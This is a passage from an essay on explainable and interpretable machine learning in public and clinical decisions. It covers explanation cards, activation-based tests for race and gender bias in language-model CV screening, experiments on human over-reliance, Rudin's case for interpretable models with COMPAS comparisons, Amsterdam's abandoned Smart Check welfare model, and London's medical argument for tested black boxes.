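where ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L, the limit on how fast the score changes, is 1. The fraction is then 0.4, and five queries give her a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply if she wants to vary several features together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for ten features, with a chance of over 90%. The same calculation gives about 200 million for twenty.

Querying also requires access to the model, which the institution has but the affected person usually does not. The new score comes from editing a record, and making the same change in real life may change other things about the person. If the woman had to move again to find a job with a regular income, the office's answer about income alone would be of little use to her.

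### Explanations that hold for similar cases

An explanation can also state which cases it covers. The office could tell the woman, "With a regular income we would not investigate you, whatever else is on your record." This is true of Model 1, which gives nobody with a regular income more than 0.20, and false of Model 2, so it answers a question that her Shapley values left open. In the framework of Günther and colleagues, explanations with such guarantees are informative even for very large classes of models. Examples are an anchor without exceptions and a counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest, which guarantees that every closer record would have had the original result. The search programs that institutions use do not provide this certainty.

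Several of the same researchers turn this into a practical proposal in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). They imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and says that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would not hurt her chances. Both assumptions can be wrong if the model is complicated.

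An explanation card gives an applicant advice and shows where it stops being valid. Researchers made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. This is guaranteed to work if she saves more than that and does not open a current account, a condition she would be unlikely to guess. According to the card, her housing makes no difference, but a new job or more dependants might.

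They also designed a SHAP card for a doctor to read. A model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22. For patients aged 53 the value is about zero, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But in one of their examples the prediction fell as age rose, because changing the age also changed the SHAP values of the other features. The card therefore also plots how much the prediction changes when only age changes, for the patient and the 50 most similar people. If the results vary widely, the doctor knows not to infer the effect of age on the prediction from the SHAP values.

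The researchers prove that if each feature's SHAP value hardly depends on the other features within some group of similar people, the model is close to a sum of one term per feature for that group. The average squared error is at most d²ε, where d is the number of features and ε is the largest amount by which a feature's SHAP value varies, on average, among people who share that feature's value. Rotterdam's model has 315 features, so d² is 99,225, and guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.01 would require ε to be at most about one ten-millionth. The true error may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound is of little use for a model with that many features.

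With a card, the institution rather than the reader has to find and state the limits of each explanation. This is easy for a single small decision tree, where the limits are the questions in the tree, but much harder for a large neural network. The reader must also trust the institution to report the limits honestly, so cards do not remove the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe.

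### Evidence from inside a language model

If a language model's written reasons omit an influence, its internal activity may still reveal it. Karvonen and Marks recorded this activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, while a model read made-up texts about people of different races and genders. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gave a direction u that tracked race, and they found one for gender in the same way. While the model read real CVs, they then moved its activity v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

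v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the activity lies along the direction. If it averages 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every CV now gets 2, and the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. This nearly closed the gaps in interview rates, which should not have happened if race and gender had played no part in the decisions.

The method also worked on a less obvious clue to race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from some CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. These colleges also differ in prestige and location, so the gap alone does not show that race mattered. But the method reduced this gap too, using a race direction that came from separate texts that did not use colleges to indicate race.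 This suggests that the models had been responding to race.

The intervention slightly affects other abilities. Two of the four models lost less than half a percentage point on a general knowledge test, but the worst affected lost 3.7 points. An employer with access to the model's internals could also run one rejected applicant's CV with and without the intervention. If the decision changed, that would suggest that race or gender had contributed to the rejection, regardless of the written reasons.

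## How officials and affected people use explanations

Even if the benefits office gives its officials a faithful explanation with every score, an official may misread it, ignore it, or find it so convincing that she stops looking for mistakes. Researchers study this by showing some people a model's result alone and others the same result with an explanation. They measure whether people understand the model, notice its errors, trust it more and make better decisions. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged or worse.

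### Whether people decide better

Explanations improve decisions very little on average, according to Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), which pools 33 studies of people sorting cases into categories. People who saw a model's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help, but most of that gain came from the prediction. They did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the prediction. If performance follows a bell curve, a random person who saw both would do better than a random person who saw only the prediction about 52.5% of the time.

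Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Explanations may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%. Accuracy did not improve further after the explanation, but the average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and they would have done much better by copying its answers.

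Some experiments have found more benefit from explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* (2025), Genc, Ahsen and colleagues asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and overruling wrong advice. People did not become measurably worse at overruling wrong advice.

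### Following a model when it is wrong

Over-reliance means following a model's result when it is wrong. An average accuracy figure can hide it. Imagine an official who reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right:

| The official sees | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the recommendation only | 640 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 740 |
| an explanation as well | 680 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 740 |

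The explanation leaves her accuracy at 74% but makes her miss 40 more of the model's errors. If those errors are recommendations to investigate honest claimants, 40 more honest claimants face an investigation.

Experiments with language models show a similar problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and people took longer to decide. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that participants who felt they understood and trusted a system better also tended to over-rely on it. People's sense that they understand a model is therefore poor evidence that they can catch its mistakes.

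A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) describes an experiment with 160 people in which those who received wrong explanations performed worse when they later had to do the task alone. An official who reads a wrong reason for a correct referral might apply the same reason to the next claimant.

Showing people the underlying evidence may help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations tended to rely on the AI more, while those who used the evidence behind its advice tended to rely on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence. Some participants noticed logical fallacies in the explanations and treated them as a warning about the advice.

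### Police officers, recruiters and clinicians

Most of these experiments use online volunteers, who lack an official's experience. Professionals may be harder to persuade. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers descriptions of crimes and asked them to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, with or without a reason, such as that robbers often flee by the motorway. The officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

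| The recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fits officers' professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the model significantly more when it agreed with their own judgment, but explanations did not significantly raise their trust. A larger study might confirm the small increase in the bottom row. The experiment could not show whether the officers chose well, but it suggests that they would overrule a model that contradicts their experience and accept one whose outputs match their prejudices.

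*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested predictive policing software on retired officers and lay people. Explanations combining text and graphics increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

For *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), researchers showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that recommended job applicants, either without explanations or with one of three kinds. Managers who knew something about AI found the dashboard more helpful and trustworthy when it included explanations, but their factual understanding of the recommendations generally did not improve.

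Individual professionals also react differently to explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, which showed similar images on which the model had based its estimate. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice might explain part of it, because everyone saw the explanations last. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers had measured beforehand, such as experience, predicted who would benefit.

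Field trials usually test the score rather than its explanation. In *Better Together?* (2025), researchers randomly chose the households for which child protection workers saw a risk score. In Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether a court received a risk score in bail cases and found little effect on its decisions. An agency could test explanations the same way, by showing every score but only a random half of the explanations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, warns that laboratory studies give participants the same kinds of relevant information in every case. Real judges also see details that vary from case to case or have nothing to do with risk.

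### Two earlier experiments

Two well-known experiments had already shown that people who understand a model can still miss its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested 3,800 online participants. In the main task, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights and others did not.

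People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model priced an unusual apartment badly, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the error, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a biased model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One, for example, over-diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the chest X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Without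 any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. An institution that counts on its staff to catch a model's errors should therefore test whether they can.

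### What affected people want to know

People assessed by a classifier often ask about more than their own score. In *Information That Matters* (2025), Timothée Schmude, Laura Koesten and colleagues let people without AI training ask questions about two systems, one of which predicted job seekers' chances of finding work. Participants asked about the systems' data and purpose, how staff would use them and how they worked. Those who thought a system was risky tended to ask why anyone wanted to use it, while those who saw little risk asked how it operated. The answers made participants more confident, but they had trouble judging their own understanding.

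Shapley values do not explain a classifier's purpose. They may not help someone find an error in her record either, because they are calculated from the record without checking whether it is correct. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that people need explanations in terms they can recognise. A police officer can check "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" against his own memory, but not "positive first principal component of arrest data".

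Credit reports offer some evidence of what people find when they can see the record itself. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with a coach. About 25% found a potentially important error, about 20% got a correction after disputing one, and about 5% had their score rise enough to move them into a lower risk category. Participants had expert help, so people reading their reports alone might find fewer errors. The study does not show whether an explanation of the score would have helped participants find more.

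There is much less evidence on recourse, meaning a change an affected person could make to get a different result. It is easier to show that participants like a counterfactual explanation, or can repeat it, than to follow refused applicants for two years to see whether they made the change and got the loan.

### Explanations that make a decision feel fair

Explanations often increase affected people's trust. The Dutch police use software to assess citizens' reports of online fraud, such as fake web shops. ALGOPOL (2021), a research project on police algorithms, found that giving people the reason for a specific decision raised their trust substantially, while describing the procedure raised it only a little. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments and concludes that explanations in any form increase trust, perhaps because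 people see that the government is making an effort.

This effect helps a police force whose software is sound, but it could also help one whose software is bad. In a small 2019 study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband, Daniel Buschek and colleagues found that explanations without any real information about the system produced about as much trust as genuine ones. However, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explanations, reports mixed effects on trust.

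Explanations can also expose unfairness. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Jonathan Dodge, Vera Liao and colleagues asked 160 people to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Participants were more likely to notice that the model had treated a defendant unfairly when they read in the explanation that his prediction would have been different if he had been of another race. An explanation is therefore less likely to make an unfair decision feel fair if it includes what was unfair, and the institution usually chooses what to include.

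### Whom people blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that software that gives reasons may draw blame away from the people who built it. The paper starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to someone's reasons for acting. If a program appears to give reasons for refusing a loan, people may treat it as the decision-maker. Psychological research also suggests that people blame an agent more if it seems to have acted intentionally or been able to prevent the harm, and explanations may make software seem to meet both conditions.

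Blame may also fall on the affected person. A letter telling a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income suggests that she could have changed the result, even if she had no way to earn more. Developers could exploit both effects to avoid responsibility. Lima and colleagues therefore recommend testing explanations on the people who will receive them, and wording them so that they do not present the program as being in charge. They also prefer models that people can read over explanations added afterwards.

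As indirect evidence, they cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one in which systems making bail decisions received about as much blame as human judges. But these experiments don't show that explanations increase the blame. Three of the same researchers later tested this in three studies with 1,153 participants, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). A system's ability to explain itself did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. This counts against the claim about developers, but it leaves open whether counterfactuals lead people to blame a refused applicant, or lead her to blame herself.

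### Where explanations do help

Developers benefit from explanations because they can act on a suspicion by changing the data and retraining the model. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its results to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the photographs it relied on. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

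People could easily recognise the snow once LIME had highlighted it. But in a 2022 paper, Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly and colleagues found that explanations often failed to reveal a false clue to users who did not already know what to look for. A heat map may not show a blurred background or a hospital's scanner settings in a way that a person would recognise.

Explanations can also help people judge when to let a model decide. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which some domain experts learned how an AI system generally made its predictions. They became better at judging their own ability and delegated tasks to the system more often and more effectively.

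Explanations are most likely to reduce over-reliance when checking them takes less work than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five studies with 731 participants. An AI system suggested which exit a maze led to, and an explanation could show the route. Checking whether a marked route hits a wall is much quicker than solving a hard maze, and in hard mazes, explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance. They made little difference in easy mazes, because people could quickly solve those on their own.

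An official in the benefits office could make a similar check if an explanation identified a payslip for £400 in a month for which the claimant had declared no income. She could compare the two entries in the file and ask the claimant about the difference. If the explanation showed only that irregular income had added 0.20 to the score, she could confirm that the claimant's income was irregular, but that would not help her tell whether the claimant had done anything wrong.

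## Models that people can read

An office whose staff can read its model does not need a separate procedure to explain the results. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use such interpretable models whenever the stakes are high. She reasons that an explanation can mislead people unless it always matches the opaque model, in which case the institution could use the explanation instead of the model. Replacing the opaque model often reduces accuracy only slightly or not at all if the data are structured, meaning that they come as a table of meaningful features.

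### Points, curves and rules

A points-based score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets one point for each of four items, which include having two or more prior arrests and being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. The total gives the risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
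|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula risk = 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), but people can use the table without it. The table gives a 45-year-old with no prior arrests a risk of 11.9% and a 20-year-old with none a risk of 50%. Anyone can see how much the risk depends on age and argue about whether it should.

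Such scores are much older than machine learning. The Burgess score of 1928, which predicted whether American prisoners would violate parole, was easy to read and openly prejudiced. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

An additive model allows more detail. It has one curve for each feature and adds up their values:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A lender's curve for late payments might rise by 0.10 for the first, by 0.05 for the second and not at all after that. Staff can plot every curve and look for odd bends. In the invented benefits office, Model 2 is additive, but Model 1 is not, because it multiplies the move by irregular income. A variant called the explainable boosting machine, included in the free software InterpretML, can handle such cases by adding terms for pairs of features, each of which staff can plot as a grid.

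A rule list consists of if-then statements that the reader tries in order, stopping at the first that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, give one for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
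2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A careful reader can find faults in this list within minutes. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record. It predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences, but predicts arrest once she turns 21.

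A program called CORELS derived the list from past cases by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Trying every possible list would take too long, so CORELS discards whole groups of lists once it can prove that none of them can beat the best one found so far. On the Florida data it finished in under a minute. The result is optimal only for this formula and these past cases, and CORELS does not test whether "arrest" was the right thing to predict.

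### Whether a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. Suppose a small decision tree gives the same result as an opaque fraud model for 90% of claimants. A claimant cannot tell whether she is in the other 10%, so she cannot rely on the tree to explain her case. If the results matched for every claimant, the office could use the tree instead of the model.

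The argument that a fully accurate explanation could replace the model is weaker for statements about one person. "With a regular income, we would not have investigated you" can be exactly true of one benefits recipient, yet the office could not use that sentence to assess the others. Rudin objects that such explanations leave out too much. She shows two heat maps of the same picture, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look almost identical.

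Rudin also says that people who cannot trust an explanation cannot trust the model behind it. That goes too far, because an office can check how often a model's flags are right without explaining any of them.

Rudin's argument is stronger when she warns that an imitation may predict a model's results well and still misdescribe how it works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a secret risk score used in American courts. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, a judge who read "high risk because he is Black" would misunderstand how the score was calculated. The defendant might still have a good complaint, since a score that ignores race can disadvantage one group, as the American hospital score did.

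### COMPAS and its simple rivals

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool owned by the company Equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on such tools, describes the COMPAS form, which has 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and produces a result from 1 to 10. In the late 2010s, several researchers tested whether courts needed such a complex tool.

Angelino and colleagues found that CORELS rule lists were correct for 66.5% of the Florida defendants on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) reported that a simple formula with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, and that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted about as well as COMPAS did. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*,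 the formula's two features were age and total number of previous convictions.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Online participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a logistic regression with five features 68%. None of these results is impressive, because police had rearrested 48% of the defendants in the sample, so someone who predicted "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time.

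The comparison also gives only limited support to Rudin's claim that readable models can match complicated ones. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin herself thinks that people could read it if Equivant published it. Its failure to beat three rules therefore shows only that the courts gained no accuracy from its secrecy and long questionnaire. A more relevant finding is that CORELS did as well on the same data as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

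Two features may also be too few for some purposes. Lin and colleagues gave their logistic regression ten more features from other datasets, including employment and substance use. Its yes/no predictions hardly improved, but it ranked people by risk more accurately, which matters to an agency that can supervise only some of them. This limits Dressel and Farid's result more than Rudin's argument, because a person can still read a logistic regression with 15 features.

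A short model has practical advantages even when it is no more accurate. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error is 73% on a form with 130 entries and 3% on a form with three. A judge can also see that the rule list ignores how serious the current charge is, and allow for that. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores it too.

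Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin was on a team that predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, where switching algorithms on the same data changed performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read the results, they found and corrected faults in the data, which improved performance much more.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin suggests a general reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. For any set of past cases, many models may be nearly as accurate as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and their abundance also causes predictive multiplicity. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can read.

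The chance that an accurate simple model exists depends on how common accurate models are and how well simple models can represent the relevant pattern. For a rough estimate, suppose that one in every 1,000 possible models is accurate enough, that 5,000 of the possible models are simple, and that simple models are as likely to be accurate as any others. The chance that at least one simple model is accurate enough is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99%. If only one model in a million is accurate enough, the chance falls to 0.5%. Both figures are too high if simple models cannot represent the pattern, because they are then less likely than others to be accurate. The features therefore have to contain the relevant information in a form that a few rules or curves can use.

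Noisy outcomes make a large set more likely. Suppose a complex model has learned the true pattern in a population perfectly, and a simple model agrees with it about 90% of people. The actual outcomes sometimes depart from the pattern at random:

| Outcomes that depart from the pattern | Complex model is right | Simple model is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 30% | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
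| 45% | 55% | 54% | 1 point |

The office loses less accuracy by choosing the simple model when the outcome is noisier. Lesia Semenova, Harry Chen, Ronald Parr and Rudin make a more general version of this argument in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023). The results of the Fragile Families Challenge are consistent with this argument, since four features predicted how children's lives turned out almost as well as thousands did.

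The table also gives institutions reasons for caution. At 45% noise, the simple model is nearly as good as the complex one only because neither is much use. That may be a reason not to predict at all. The simple model also misclassifies the same 10% of people at every level of noise. If most of them are disabled claimants, a one-point gap in average accuracy hides a serious fault. Real errors in records are also often not random. In Rotterdam, for example, investigators looked harder at some groups than at others.

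### Newer models, images and free text

Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models existed. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables so that they can make predictions from a new table without the usual training. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues report that their model, TabPFN, beat the leading older methods, including large collections of decision trees, on average on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. We can therefore no longer assume that all good algorithms perform alike on structured data.

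However, an average over many datasets does not show what a court or a benefits office would gain. The newer evidence on predicting people's lives still mostly favours Rudin, since the complex models that Cantrell and colleagues tested typically predicted almost no better than a single feature. Her claim is best checked for each decision.

Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stricter proposal would ban an opaque model wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She admits that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful systems. A weakness of the reporting rule is that a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to build a good interpretable one for comparison.

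Her claim about accuracy does not cover raw images, where deep learning has a large advantage and a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. For images, she describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One of them classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures, and the similarity scores determine the result. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But another opaque calculation produces each similarity score, so a reader can learn that the throat affected the result but not which of its features were similar.

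Free text has to be converted into features before a rule list can use it. The New York team did this with repair tickets, but it took a great deal of work. A language model can read a case file directly, and in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's choice is no longer available where such models have become part of an institution's infrastructure. He proposes using the language model to extract facts such as income and residency from the text, and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram that experts draw up in advance to show how facts affect one another's probabilities.

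A claimant could challenge a link in that diagram, which she cannot do with a language model's weights. She would still need to check the extracted facts against her file, because the step from text to facts stays opaque. Leonelli calls this step the most uncertain part of his design but offers no test of its accuracy. He also overstates how little choice remains. An employer that asks a language model to rate CVs could instead use it only to list each applicant's qualifications.

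### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried what Rudin recommends. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications to investigate. It chose an explainable boosting machine over more opaque alternatives, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Lighthouse investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

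The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation worthy", and the city admitted that this label depended on staff's subjective judgment. Applications with a score above 0.56 would go to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

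The city then tested how the model treated different groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
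| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By three of these measures the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harsher on Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the share of applicants whom staff judged worth investigating differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If that difference partly reflects prejudice among staff, even the count of "wrong" flags is unreliable.

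The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all Western and all non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. It retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which staff had found a problem with a non-Western applicant and more weight to those in which they had not. For Western applicants it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants widened. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model was better than staff at identifying which applications needed checking.

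In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men, reversing the original model's biases.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. Over half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

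The project's staff wanted another year of testing. But they could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

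Staff could read every curve in Smart Check, but the curves could not show that the model wrongly flagged women or Dutch applicants more often, because gender and nationality were not among its features. Staff discovered these disparities by comparing the model's flags with investigators' conclusions. Because the model was readable, journalists could invent an applicant and see how each feature changed the score. But readability could not correct the subjective labels or the differences between past and new cases.

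It also did not address objections to the project itself. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which the city had consulted, asked the city to stop the project. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

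Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers. The city's own tests had shown that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Caseworkers have no formula that anyone can read, and by June 2025 the city had postponed its promised report on their biases several times.

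## Whether people are owed reasons, and of what kind

Amsterdam gave up a model that its staff could interpret and went back to caseworkers, whose judgment nobody can inspect. Suppose another city had an opaque classifier that outperformed its caseworkers, with fewer needless investigations in every group. If an applicant asked why it had selected her for investigation, the city could tell her only that the classifier had done well in tests. Some philosophers think this could be a good enough answer, while others think the city owes her an explanation however well the classifier performs.

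### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people can have good reason to rely on a classifier that nobody can explain, and that careful testing matters most. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.

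Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers also tested whether large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent cancer in people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those who took them were getting more cancer. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". But he wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, and hospitals to compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients.

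Most classifiers have not passed a test like a drug trial, which compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The usual test of a classifier measures how often its results match the records of past cases, which does not show what will happen when people start using it. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) later compared clinics before and after they installed such software. Radiologists correctly cleared 87.2% of women without cancer after the change, down from 90.2%. Biopsies rose by almost 20%, but the share of cancers found did not improve significantly.

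A newer system built with deep learning did better in a randomised trial of 80,033 Swedish women. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) reported that radiologists using it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Still, the trial provides much closer to the kind of evidence London asks for, and it did so without anyone having to explain how the network works.

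London also discusses a case in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a readable model trained on the same records had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and the researchers feared that the networks had learned this too. Asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, but the asthmatic patients had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

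London replies that such a model correctly predicts deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is true, but the researchers discovered the problem because one of their models was readable. A test against past records would not have revealed it, since the asthmatic patients in those records did survive more often. A trial might have revealed it, but only after doctors had sent some asthmatic patients home.

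A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions if doctors are more willing to use it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, point out that clinicians may prefer systems they can understand. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time on their own. If they follow an opaque system in 40% of cases, and it is right 90% of the time, they will be right in 81% of cases overall. If they follow an interpretable system in 80% of cases, and it is right 86% of the time, they will be right in about 84%. A hospital can measure whether its doctors behave like this.

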